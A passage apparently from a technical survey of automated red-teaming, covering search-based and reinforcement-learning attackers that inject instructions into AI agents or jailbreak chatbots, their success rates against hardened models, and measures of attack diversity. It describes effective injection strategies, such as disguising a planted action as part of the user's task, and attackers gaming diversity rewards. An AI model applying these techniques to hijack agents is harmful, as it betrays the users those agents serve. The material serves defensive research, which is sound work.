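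Refinement uses failed attacks to write better ones. The attacker reads the target's reply, a judge scores how close the attempt came, and the attacker revises the attack. A method called PAIR repeats this over several rounds, in several parallel conversations. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) writes several revisions of each surviving attack, scores them all and continues with only the best few. Evolutionary search keeps a grid of different kinds of attack and produces new candidates from them over many generations. It doesn't discard low-scoring attacks early, so an unusual attack has time to improve. A search of this kind achieved the highest success rates against recent injection defences, according to He and colleagues.

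Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, measured what such searches cost. (Chenlong Yin is the first author of both papers.) They ran three methods, all with Qwen3-4B as the attacker, against Meta-SecAlign-8B, an open model that Meta trained to ignore planted instructions. One of the methods, here called the strategy library, rewrites attacks according to a prepared list of injection strategies and then refines them. The 1,700 cases came from 13 sets of question-answering, retrieval and long-document tasks. Dividing the average cost by the average success rate gives a rough price for each case broken:

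| Search method | Queries to the target per case | Success rate | Queries per case broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 43.8 | 16% | about 270 |
| TAP | 48.3 | 11% | about 440 |
| Strategy library | 114.2 | 21% | about 540 |

PAIR usually used most of the 50 queries it was allowed per case and still failed. The figures exclude calls to the attacker and the judge, so the total number of model calls was higher.

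The same searches did far better against a target with no special defence. On an ordinary Qwen3-4B, PAIR and TAP both succeeded in 68% of cases and the strategy library in 99%. But just stating the planted instruction worked 63% of the time, so PAIR and TAP added little. Search depends on the judge scoring near misses higher than hopeless attempts, which it can't do when a hardened target ignores every attack in the same way.

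These methods also start from scratch on each new case. Kurakin and colleagues' agent swarms avoid some of this waste by sharing what they find, but they still start a new search for every case. Training stores what the attacker has learned in its weights, so the attacker can use that knowledge on every later case.

### Rewarding the attacker for success

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, were among the first to train a language model to attack another. They used Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, to attack a chatbot built on the same model. Gopher wrote half a million questions that could open a conversation, and a small classifier judged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies, about 3.7%, to be offensive.

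Perez and colleagues then raised the success rate in stages. When they showed the attacker five of its earlier questions, chosen to favour those that had worked, 7.7% of new questions succeeded. Fine-tuning it on the successful questions gave 8.7%. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the attacker more when the classifier scored the reply as more offensive, raised the rate to 42.3%. By then 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker kept producing one kind of question that worked.

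A seven-billion-parameter version of Gopher did about as well as the full model in the stages where both were tried. Its attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time without examples and 9.8% with them. This is encouraging for anyone using a small attacker, but the chatbot had little protection and failed often enough that any fluent questioner could have found some failures.

*No Offense Taken* (2023) repeated the approach with GPT-2 Large, a much smaller model, and showed that reinforcement learning did little for an attacker that rarely succeeded to begin with. That attacker's success rate rose only from 3.7% to 4.2%, while a version first trained on better examples rose from 42% to 69%.

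Several recent attackers are trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each goal, such as getting an email agent to forward a file, the attacker writes a group of K attacks. The developer plants each attack in material that the target will read, then runs the target. The attack earns a reward of 1 if a judge finds that the target carried out the planted instruction, and 0 otherwise.

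The attacker then becomes more likely to write the attacks that beat their group's average and less likely to write the others. The weight A_i on each attack is the one given earlier, the reward minus the group's mean, divided by its standard deviation. With one success in a group of eight, the successful attack gets a weight of about +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. With four successes, the weights are +1 and −1, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. Training changes the attacker's weights to increase

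$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} m_i A_i-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad m_i=\begin{cases}\min(\rho_i,\,1+c) & \text{if } A_i>0\\ \max(\rho_i,\,1-c) & \text{if } A_i\le 0\end{cases}$$

Here ρ_i is the probability the updated attacker gives to attack i, divided by the probability it gave before the update. The small constant c removes the incentive to push this ratio far from 1, which limits how much one batch can change the model. The last term measures how far the attacker π has moved from its starting model π_ref, and β sets the penalty for moving.

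Because equal rewards teach the attacker nothing, a group is useful only if it contains at least one success and one failure. Yin, Jin and colleagues call such a group informative. If a single attack succeeds with probability s, the chance of an informative group is

$$1-(1-s)^K-s^K$$

The two group sizes below are those of the leading published methods:

| Chance that one attack succeeds | Informative groups, K = 8 | Informative groups, K = 15 |
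|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 54% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.15% |

At a 5% success rate, the attacker gets plenty to learn from. At 0.1%, more than 98% of groups teach it nothing at either group size, and the developer would need nearly 700 attempts per group to make half of the groups informative.

### RL-Hammer and PISmith

Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) ran into this limit in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* with an attacker based on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. They trained it on 310 goals from InjecAgent, a test that gives the agent only two tools, one the user needs and one the attacker wants it to use. With plain GRPO, the attacker's success rate reached about 60% against another copy of Llama-3.1-8B but stayed near zero against commercial or specially hardened models, however long they trained.

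Practising on an easy target first did not solve the problem, because the attacker overfitted to that target. But Wen and colleagues noticed that partway through this practice, the attacker occasionally wrote an attack that also worked on the hard target. Their method, RL-Hammer, therefore trains the attacker against both targets at once. An attack gets a reward of 1 if it breaks both models, a fraction α if it breaks only the hard one, 1 − α if it breaks only the easy one, and 0 if it breaks neither. Even when every attack fails on the hard target, successes on the easy one create differences in reward within the group, and an attack that works on both gets a higher reward than one that works only on the easy target.

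They also removed the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty usually protects a model's general abilities, but an attacker doesn't need those, and even a small penalty made the attacker noticeably weaker. The results below are for one attack on each of 100 goals that the attacker had not trained on. The easy target was Llama-3.1-8B, and the GPT-5 run added GPT-5-mini as a target.

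| Target | Untrained attacker | Trained on the easy target only | Trained on this target as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 0% | 43% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1% | 0% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 0% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 13% | 77% |

(Wen and colleagues write that the attacker reached at least 80% on every target, but their own table has lower figures for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.)

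This is strong evidence that a small trained attacker can beat a much more capable target. After training, the same eight-billion-parameter model went from no successes against GPT-5 to a 72% success rate. But the skill was specific to the target, as an attacker trained on GPT-5-mini never succeeded against GPT-5.

InjecAgent is also an easy setting for an attacker, because the agent has only two tools, one of which is the unwanted one. In AgentDojo, where the agent has all its usual tools and must complete a whole task, RL-Hammer succeeded 51% of the time against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Wen and colleagues gave the agents the same instructions as ordinary user requests, GPT-4o carried out only 63% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 40%, so those rates are a more realistic ceiling for the attack than 100%. The recipe also worked for jailbreaks, with 99% success against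 GPT-4o and 97% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

Training took 99,200 attacks (eight on each of 310 goals, repeated 40 times), and each had to run against every target. Wen and colleagues point out that a provider might notice so many attacks and ban the account. A developer attacking its own model doesn't face that risk, but still has to pay for the queries.

PISmith, a method Yin, Geng and colleagues introduced in March 2026, doesn't use the easy target. Its attacker is Qwen3-4B, half the size of RL-Hammer's, and it writes attacks in groups of 15. They found that plain GRPO fails in two ways when successes are rare. The attacker repeats the few attacks that happened to work and stops trying anything else. Even if it keeps exploring, the many failures dilute what it could learn from a success.

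For the first problem, PISmith adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely the attacker spreads its choice of next word. The bonus is largest when successes are scarce, and it switches off once entropy is high enough, because an attacker that always gains from randomness ends up writing gibberish. For the second, it multiplies the weight of each success by

$$\gamma(\bar r)=1+(\gamma_{\max}-1)\,\frac{\tau-\bar r}{\tau}\qquad\text{when } \bar r<\tau$$

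where r̄ is the share of attacks that succeeded, τ is 0.5 and γ_max is 5. With one success in a group of 15, ordinary GRPO gives the success a weight of 3.7, which the 14 failures exactly cancel between them. PISmith raises it to about 16.7, so the success dominates the update.

Both changes raised the success rate. Against Meta-SecAlign-8B, averaged over the 13 sets of tasks, single attacks from plain GRPO worked 5% of the time. Weighting the successes alone raised this to 9%, the entropy bonus alone to 57%, and the two together to 87%. RL-Hammer reached 48% in the same tests. With ten attempts per case, PISmith succeeded on nearly every case, even though it had trained on only 100 examples from one of the 13 sets. It needed 32,000 queries including training, or about 19 per case. The searches with the same untrained model needed hundreds for each case they broke.

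PISmith also did well against OpenAI's small models, with success rates of 95% to 100% for single attacks on InjecAgent. AgentDojo was harder. After training only on office tasks, the attacker succeeded there against GPT-5-nano in 24% of single attempts and in 38% of cases within ten attempts. When Yin, Geng and colleagues added coding tasks from AgentDyn to the training data, the rates on AgentDojo rose to 52% and 75%. The first rates were therefore low at least partly because of narrow training, rather than a limit on what a four-billion-parameter model could learn. The new data was both larger and more varied, so the experiment doesn't show whether size or variety helped more.

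These results measure only attack success. When He and colleagues trained defenders on attacks from both methods, PISmith's attacks succeeded more often but did not produce the more robust defender.

### Harder targets, one step at a time

By September 2026, neither method could get started against OpenAI's newer models. Yin, Jin and colleagues used each method to train Qwen3-4B against GPT-5.6-Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra, and no attack succeeded. RL-Hammer's easy target did not help, because the attacks that worked on an undefended model were too different from those that would work on these two.

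Their own method keeps PISmith's training unchanged and replaces the target in stages. The attacker trains against a model that it can already break occasionally, then moves to a harder one, and so on up to the model that the developer cares about. They trained on AgentDyn's coding tasks and tested on all 560 cases, with these results:

| Training | Test target | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
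| PISmith or RL-Hammer | Luna | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, then Luna | Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna | Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, then Terra | Luna | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| PISmith or RL-Hammer | Terra | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Terra | Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, then Terra | Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

The attacker's success depended almost entirely on which model it practised on first. Yin, Jin and colleagues compared the attacks that each version wrote for one case. Practice on GPT-4o-mini, an easy target, had taught the attacker to cancel the user's task with blunt commands, which fail against models trained to resist injections because those models recognise them at once. Practice on GPT-5-nano taught it to leave the user's task in place and present the planted action as part of it. Later stages of training refined this approach by dropping the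 threats and long arguments.

A developer can test a stepping stone before a full round of training by freezing the current attacker, running it against the next target and checking whether it ever succeeds. The attacker that had trained only on GPT-5-nano failed in all 1,800 attempts against Terra, which, if the attempts were independent, is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.17%. The attacker that had also trained on Luna succeeded in 1.9% of attempts, all on about 11 of the 180 coding cases. Those few successes were enough for it to learn from. After training against Terra, it broke 58% of the coding cases within ten attempts, along with 45% of the everyday tasks and 32% of the shopping tasks, neither of which it had trained on.

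Success on one hard target also carried over to others. The attacker trained on Terra broke 47% of cases within ten attempts against GPT-6-Luna, and between 22% and 95% against five other models it had not trained against. Further training raised its success rate against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 from 35.5% to 82.3%. The improved attacker then broke 73.9% of cases on Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta had described as more resistant to injections. Giving the target more time to reason made little difference. Attacks on Terra succeeded in 48% of cases at its low reasoning setting and 44% at its high one.

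The Terra attacker did less well against GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in the family, breaking only 7.3% of cases within ten attempts. Yin, Jin and colleagues could not afford to train against Sol, but training against Terra had produced rapid gains from a slightly lower starting success rate. Further training would probably raise the success rate against Sol, though nobody has shown by how much.

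These results suggest that an attacker that never succeeds when only prompted might succeed after training in stages. In the tests by Kurakin and colleagues, smaller Gemini models made thousands of attempts on Gemini 4 Argon without success, but they were only prompted to attack. A developer is well placed to supply the stages, since it has its own older models and can use unfinished versions of the new one as targets. Self-play, in which attacker and defender train together, gives the attacker a similar series of gradually harder targets.

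A learned reward is another way, besides staged training, to find a signal when every attempt fails. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) uses one that compares candidate attacks with each other, so that one failure can score better than another. It also rewards attacks that leave the user's own task intact. A developer running the agent in a sandbox would know whether that task had finished properly, which an outsider seldom would.

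The difficulty of getting started also matters for testing, because any defence looks good against an attacker that never learned to attack. *Heads of Security* (2026), a study of one defence, tests it with RL-Hammer attackers, including some trained against GPT-5.6-Luna with an easier second target. It reports the attackers' success rates during training separately for the main and easy targets, so readers can check whether the attackers had learned to attack at all.

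### Goals outside the training set

RL-Hammer and PISmith train attackers only to make an agent or assistant follow a planted instruction. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) set out to train an attacker that could pursue any goal described in plain language, such as producing malware or leaking data through a web address. They trained Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model with ordinary safety training, on goals from garak, an open-source tool that scans language models for weaknesses.

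For each training goal, a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote specific examples, ways to disguise the request and criteria for judging success. The attacker then trained with GRPO against one of three open models, and a language model used the criteria to decide the reward. On goals from its training, the best attacker succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 34% for the untrained model. On new goals, it succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the untrained model. Another version, trained against Qwen3-8B, succeeded on new goals 38% of the time.

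The attacker kept only a small part of its improvement on new goals. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because a language model judged attacks on the familiar goals and garak's own detection programs judged attacks on the new ones. For some of the new goals, the larger model had also distorted the description so much that both attackers scored zero. But success on some new goals peaked before the end of training, which suggests that the attacker was also overfitting to the goals it trained on.

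Padmakumar and colleagues left it to future work to test whether these attacks would be useful for training a defender. The targets were also small open models, so the study doesn't show that a general-purpose attacker of this size can beat a well-defended model.

### Starting from attacks that people found

Human examples can supply an idea that a weak model would not have reached by itself, leaving the model only to vary it. *Rapid Response* (2024) applied this to new jailbreaks. A language model takes a few examples of a new attack and generates many similar ones, which the developer uses to train a guard, a separate model that screens requests. The trained guard greatly reduced the success of both the observed jailbreaks and unfamiliar ones, while wrongly blocking only slightly more harmless requests. *Rapid Response* found that generating more examples was important for generalising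 from so few. A model that can only change the wording would presumably help less than one that can transfer the idea to a different request.

The approach involves a delay, because someone must use the attack and the developer must notice it before the multiplying can begin. WildTeaming, which Jiang and colleagues published the same year, drew on a larger supply of human ideas by mining tactics from real users' conversations with chatbots. Padmakumar and colleagues credit it with increasing the variety of attack strategies, but say that, like other work of the time, it relied on a content-safety classifier as its judge and so covered only the kinds of harm such classifiers recognise.

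More recent methods start search or training from human ideas. One example is the strategy library that Yin, Geng and colleagues tested, which beat PAIR and TAP with the same attacker but used more than twice as many queries. Their own method, PISmith, also had some human help, because in most of its tests the attacker's instructions suggested presenting the planted instruction as a new requirement of the user's task. Plain GRPO did badly even with the same hint, so the hint doesn't explain PISmith's advantage over it, but PISmith's attacker did not discover the whole strategy by itself. Padmakumar and colleagues took their disguises from a larger model instead of from people, which is faster but limits the attacker to what that model can suggest.

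Human-written attacks are least useful when a developer reuses them unchanged. The best of six templates supplied with AgentDojo worked 23% of the time against GPT-4o-mini but only 1% against GPT-5-nano. AgentDyn's standard template failed every time against a recent DeepSeek model, but the attacker that Yin, Jin and colleagues had trained on Terra broke the same model in 71% of single attempts. Testing with the template alone might have made the model look robust.

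Even general advice from people can go out of date. Yin, Jin and colleagues instructed the attacker to override the agent's task and sound authoritative and urgent. In the case they examined closely, the attacker trained against GPT-4o-mini followed these instructions, while the one trained against Terra kept the user's task and calmly added a step to it.

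## Measuring the diversity of the attacks

Ten thousand successful attacks may contain thousands of ideas or only a few ideas in thousands of wordings, and the success rate doesn't show which. When RL-Hammer's attacker underwent mode collapse, Wen and colleagues found that it often put the same opening and closing sentences around every goal. Anyone could have used those sentences as a template without the attacker. Separate training runs settled on different strategies, so a developer could get some variety by training several attackers.

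The number of attack strategies in the collection is what matters for training a defender. Strategies are hard to count automatically, so researchers usually measure something easier, such as how many words the attacks share. An attacker can score well on such a measure without finding new strategies, especially if its training rewards a high score.

### Word overlap, embedding distance and entropy

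The simplest measures compare words. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many short runs of words in one text also occur in another. Self-BLEU computes this score for each attack against the rest of its collection and averages the results. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a study of red-teaming with different personas, reports diversity as 1 minus self-BLEU to match earlier work. An attacker can raise this diversity score just by swapping synonyms.

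Embedding distance is meant to measure how much texts differ in meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine distance between two attacks is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. But an attack's content includes its goal and any padding as well as its strategy, so two attacks that use the same trick may be far apart if one tries to steal a password and the other tries to book a flight.

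Wen and colleagues tried rewarding RL-Hammer's attacker for variety as well as success. The table's three middle columns show how similar the attacks were to each other, so lower figures mean more apparent variety. The third of these columns uses ratings from GPT-4o-mini.

| Variety reward | Word overlap (BLEU) | Embedding similarity | Rated similarity | Success, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
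| No attacker, goal stated plainly | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 31% |
| None | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Low word overlap | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Low embedding similarity | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Both | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 97% |

The attacker learned to satisfy every reward while succeeding almost as often. With both rewards, its attacks had lower embedding similarity than plain statements of the goals. But when Wen and colleagues read the attacks, they found the same strategy throughout. The attacker had changed capitalization and phrasing to reduce word overlap, and had put an irrelevant question before the usual instruction to reduce embedding similarity. The questions apparently also distorted GPT-4o-mini's similarity rating, which fell from 0.96 to 0.01.

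Embedding distance is more informative when training doesn't reward it. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, used it to check the loss of variety that Bullwinkel and colleagues had reported when they trained attackers and defenders together. Tava trained three attackers based on Qwen2.5-14B, each alongside a smaller defender, and rewarded them only for success. At each check, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. Write d_b(u) for the average cosine distance between attacks on request b after u updates. The share of the original diversity that remains is

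$$\text{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

This measure compares only attacks on the same request, so differences in goals do not count as diversity. After 24 updates, the three attackers had kept 63%, 61% and 63% of their original spread. Over the same period, their first-attempt success rates against a frozen copy of the original defender rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

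Some of the decline in diversity may come from attacks getting longer. Longer attacks tended to lie closer together even before training, and in two of the three runs the average attack roughly doubled in length. Comparing attacks of similar length reduced the measured loss of diversity from 37–39% to 28–32%. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing intermediate results, which could exaggerate the decline slightly. But diversity fell in all three runs and in the larger set of attacks written during training, so the decline is probably real.

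PISmith's training rewards token entropy, the spread of the attacker's choices for each token (a word or piece of a word). If the next token is k with probability p_k, the entropy of that choice is

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

Yin, Geng and colleagues chose this reward because the more alike the attacks become, the less likely the attacker is to discover a new strategy. But an attacker can keep its entropy high while using only one strategy. If it always uses the same trick but picks between two synonyms at even odds in ten places, it can write 1,024 different attacks, and its choices have ten bits of entropy. An attacker that picks at even odds between two entirely different strategies, and always words each the same way, has only one bit. According to He and colleagues, PISmith's bonus also shrinks as successes become common, so the pressure to explore eases as soon as the attacker finds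 one strategy that works.

### Labels from a list of techniques

Another approach is to sort the attacks into named techniques and measure how evenly they are spread. *ASPIRE* (2026), a system for automated injection tests, uses two standard formulas. With K categories and a share p_k of the attacks in category k, they are

$$H_{\text{norm}}=\frac{-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k}{\ln K},\qquad D=1-\sum_k p_k^2$$

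H_norm is the entropy of the distribution of attacks across categories, scaled to equal 1 when every category has the same number of attacks. D, the Gini-Simpson index, is the chance that two attacks drawn at random belong to different categories.

The Gini-Simpson index depends mostly on the most common categories. If 90% of attacks use one technique and 10% use another, D is 0.18. If the remaining 10% are instead split evenly among ten techniques, D rises only to 0.189, even though the number of techniques has grown from two to eleven. Entropy rises by about 70%. A developer can use D to check whether a few easy tricks dominate, but needs entropy or a simple count when looking for rare techniques.

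*ASPIRE* applies the formulas separately to the method that gets the instruction in, the place it is hidden and the harm it causes. An attacker that used one method to move money, steal passwords and delete files could score well for diversity of harm but would score low for diversity of method. A developer who combined the three scores could miss the repeated method.

Tava's results show that diversity measured by labels can differ greatly from diversity measured by embedding distance. A program assigned each successful attack to the nearest of seven descriptions, such as role play or a fictional or hypothetical framing. At the end of training, 79% of the first attacker's successes used a fictional or hypothetical framing, while the third attacker's were spread over four techniques, with shares of 32%, 30%, 19% and 17%. Their Gini-Simpson indexes are about 0.36 and 0.74, yet the two attackers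 had kept almost exactly the same share of their embedding spread.

The labels also depend on the list of techniques. Tava's program could label an attack "Other" if it resembled none of the descriptions, but it assigned every one of the 5,616 successes from the last stage of training to one of the seven techniques. An attack that combined several techniques still got a single label, and nobody checked the labels by hand. The program might well have labeled a new technique as the most similar one on the list.

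### Rainbow Teaming's grid

A developer can also build the list of techniques into the search. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) did this for jailbreaks with quality-diversity search, the evolutionary method described earlier. Its grid crossed ten categories of harm with ten attack styles, such as role play or misspelling, and each of the 100 cells held the most effective attack found so far for that combination.

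At each step, the program picks an attack from the grid and chooses a different cell as its destination, favouring cells with weak attacks. A language model, here Llama 2 70B, rewrites the attack to fit the destination's harm and style. The target answers the new attack, and a judge compares this answer with the answer to the destination's current attack. The program keeps whichever attack drew the more harmful answer in that cell. After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the attacks in the grid worked against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

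A full grid can contain fewer than 100 different attacks, or even fewer than ten styles, because the program labels each attack with the cell it requested and does not check what the model wrote. Samvelyan and colleagues saw that effective attacks could spread across many cells almost unchanged, so they added a filter that rejects a rewrite if it shares too many words with the original. Removing the filter raised the success rate from 92% to 99%, but it also raised self-BLEU from 0.42 to 0.79. The filter compares wording, so the same strategy in different words would still pass.

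*RainbowPlus* (2025), a later version of the method, notes that keeping only one attack per cell also limited diversity. *OpenRT* (2026), which ran many attack methods within one framework, measured a diversity score below 0.001 for its own Rainbow Teaming runs because they produced nearly identical prompts for different requests. The two studies used different set-ups, so their scores aren't comparable, but designing a method for diversity evidently doesn't guarantee it. In *OpenRT*, diversity and success often didn't go together. One method succeeded 97.5% of the time against GPT-5.2 with a diversity score of 0.174, while another with varied attacks succeeded only 11% of the time.

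Samvelyan and colleagues also trained a defender on their attacks. They filled 15 grids with attacks on Llama 2 7B, trained the model to refuse the attacks from 12 of them and tested it on the other three. The success rate of these held-out attacks fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the whole search again on the trained model, 39% of the attacks in the new grid worked. The held-out attacks came from the same process as the training attacks, so they made the defence look much stronger than the new search did.

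### Rewarding differences in style

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that an attacker with varied goals could still reuse a single format, such as a satirical newspaper column, for all of them. So they tried to reward differences in strategy more directly. Their attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5 and their target was GPT-4 Turbo, which also makes this an early case of a weaker model attacking a stronger one.

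They separated the choice of goals from the writing of attacks. A language model first produced thousands of goals, each with its own test of success. The attacker then made several attempts at a goal in a row, and each attempt after the first earned a reward for differing from the earlier ones. To stop differences in goal from counting, they found the directions in which the embeddings of the goals varied and removed these from the embedding of each attack. If φ(p) is the embedding of attack p and P is the projection onto the goal directions, the rest represents style:

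$$\phi_{\text{style}}(p)=\phi(p)-\phi(p)P,\qquad R_{\text{div}}=1-\max_{t<T}\ \text{sim}\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(p_t),\,\phi_{\text{style}}(p_T)\big)$$

The diversity reward compares attempt T with the most similar earlier attempt. The researchers multiplied it by the reward for success, so an attempt had to both succeed and differ from earlier ones to score well. They also penalised long attacks, because the attacker had found that adding arbitrary text was an easy way to make an attack look different.

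The results for jailbreaks are averages over ten attempts at each goal. Both diversity scores use embeddings, and higher scores mean more variety.

| Attacker | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Rewarded for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Rewarded for novelty (an earlier method) | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Given varied goals, one attempt in training | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
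| Several attempts, overall diversity rewarded | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Several attempts, style diversity rewarded | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The style reward restored much of the variety that ordinary reinforcement learning had removed and kept most of the success. The gain was less clear on injections because results differed widely between training runs. The scores may also overstate how well all these attackers did. Beutel and colleagues found that attacks from the earlier novelty method looked fairly uniform to a human reader despite seemingly high diversity scores. Their own attackers often ignored the assigned goal and pursued whatever the general harm classifier would count as a success. When each attack had to achieve its assigned goal, the two attackers trained with several attempts succeeded only 3% of the time.

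Beutel and colleagues didn't train a defender on these attacks, so they left open whether the extra variety would have made one more robust.

### Whether more successful attacks train a better defender

He and colleagues tested that in November 2026. They ran RL-Hammer and PISmith on the 560 AgentDyn tasks, with Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B as the targets, and kept every attack that worked. PISmith looked better by the usual measures. On Qwen3-4B, it broke 68.75% of the tasks at least once during training and collected 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. The two were close on Llama-3.1-8B, where PISmith broke 27.32% and collected 1,783 attacks, and RL-Hammer broke 25.18% and collected 1,671.

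They then trained a separate defender on each collection in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains the agent to copy the actions the original model took when no attack was present. Reinforcement learning lets the agent choose its own actions and rewards it only if it finishes the user's task without carrying out the planted one.

He and colleagues tested the defenders on 40 AgentDojo tasks outside the training set, against three unfamiliar attacks. One was a static attack that imitates the formatting of chat messages. The others were TAP, with up to 250 attempts per task, and an evolutionary search, with up to 248. The table shows the highest of the three success rates for each defender and, in brackets, the number of tasks broken. The last column is for their own attacker, PIPETTE.

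| Defender and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11) | 47.5% (19) | 20.0% (8) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) | 2.5% (1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) | 10.0% (4) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) | 5.0% (2) |

In three of the four settings, PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defender. This is suggestive, but the evidence is thin. The largest difference is 19 tasks against 11, or 20 percentage points. If the two sets of results are treated as independent samples, its standard error is

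$$\sqrt{\frac{0.475\times0.525}{40}+\frac{0.275\times0.725}{40}}\approx 0.106$$

or nearly 11 points, so the difference is a little under two standard errors. The other differences are only one or two tasks, and one of them goes the other way. If each comparison were a coin toss, at least three of the four would favour RL-Hammer 31% of the time. The two Llama comparisons also say little about the value of extra successes, because the attackers had done almost equally well there.

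The news report *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) calls the study a small, tough test. The study used 40 tasks chosen because simple attacks already worked on them against an undefended Qwen3-4B. The rates therefore come from a stress test on known weak spots and would probably be lower on ordinary tasks.

The largest difference has another possible explanation. The Qwen3-4B defender trained by reinforcement learning on RL-Hammer's attacks finished 53 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the one trained on PISmith's finished 59. An agent that completes fewer tasks of any kind will also carry out fewer planted instructions. The results therefore don't establish that training against a more successful attacker produces a worse defender, but they do show that PISmith's much higher success rate brought no clear benefit.

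### PIPETTE's strategy dictionary

He and colleagues suspected that PISmith had reused a few strategies on more tasks. To check, they needed a measure of diversity that ignored wording and goals, so they adapted one from jailbreak research. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) breaks jailbreaks down into recurring techniques and claims that apparently new attacks largely recombine old ones. If that is right, a defender could prepare for many future attacks by learning a limited set of techniques, and the variety of its training attacks would matter as well as their number.

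For injections, the process starts with a small language model that reads each successful attack and lists the ways it redirects the agent. The model quotes the relevant words and explains in general terms how they work, leaving out details such as account numbers. An embedding model turns each explanation into a vector. The next step looks for 32 basic vectors, the strategy dictionary, that can approximately rebuild all the explanations, using only a few for each:

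$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\ \tfrac12\lVert X-D\Gamma\rVert_F^2+\alpha\lVert\Gamma\rVert_{1,1}$$

X contains the explanation vectors, D the dictionary and Γ the weights that combine dictionary entries into explanations. The left-hand term is the error in rebuilding X, and the right-hand term, with strength α, penalises large or numerous weights. A language model then names each entry from the explanations that best match it, and near-duplicates are merged. One resulting entry describes attacks that falsely present the user's task as finished and then set a new one. Another describes attacks that disguise the planted goal as an item on the agent's to-do list.

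The explainability score measures how well a dictionary accounts for an attack. The program extracts the attack's explanations as before and finds the few dictionary entries that best rebuild each one. A larger language model reads the descriptions of the top five entries and rates from 1 to 5 how completely they explain the attack. The score is the average of these ratings after they are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

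The rating rules are strict, so an attack can score low when it adds just one new idea to a familiar one. Suppose an attack has two critical components and one minor one, and the dictionary covers the minor component and one of the critical ones. Critical components count double, so the coverage is three fifths, which gives a rating of 2. The missing critical component then takes off a point, which leaves the lowest possible rating of 1.

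He et al. built a dictionary from each attacker's collection after every 25 training steps and used it to explain the static chat-formatting attacks, which none of the attackers had seen. If an attacker kept finding relevant strategies, the score should have kept rising. RL-Hammer's score levelled off early, at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B. PISmith's stopped improving or drifted down after the first 50 steps.

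To explain declines in PISmith's score, He and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies crowded out rarer ones when the program fitted the 32 entries. The collection can't have lost strategies, since each dictionary drew on everything collected so far. The score thus depends partly on how common each strategy is in the collection. Nobody has checked the language model's ratings against human judgements, and the test used only one family of unseen attacks. Still, the plateau fits what Wen and colleagues found when they read RL-Hammer's attacks.

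### Rewarding new strategies

PIPETTE's attacker earns an extra reward for successful attacks that the current dictionary explains poorly. If ES is the explainability score, the reward is

$$r_{\text{cov}}=\begin{cases}1-\text{ES} & \text{if the attack succeeds}\\ 0 & \text{if it fails}\end{cases}$$

A successful attack with a score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.1, and one with a score of 0.1 gets 0.9. Failed attacks get no reward, so the attacker can't increase its reward with strange text that doesn't work.

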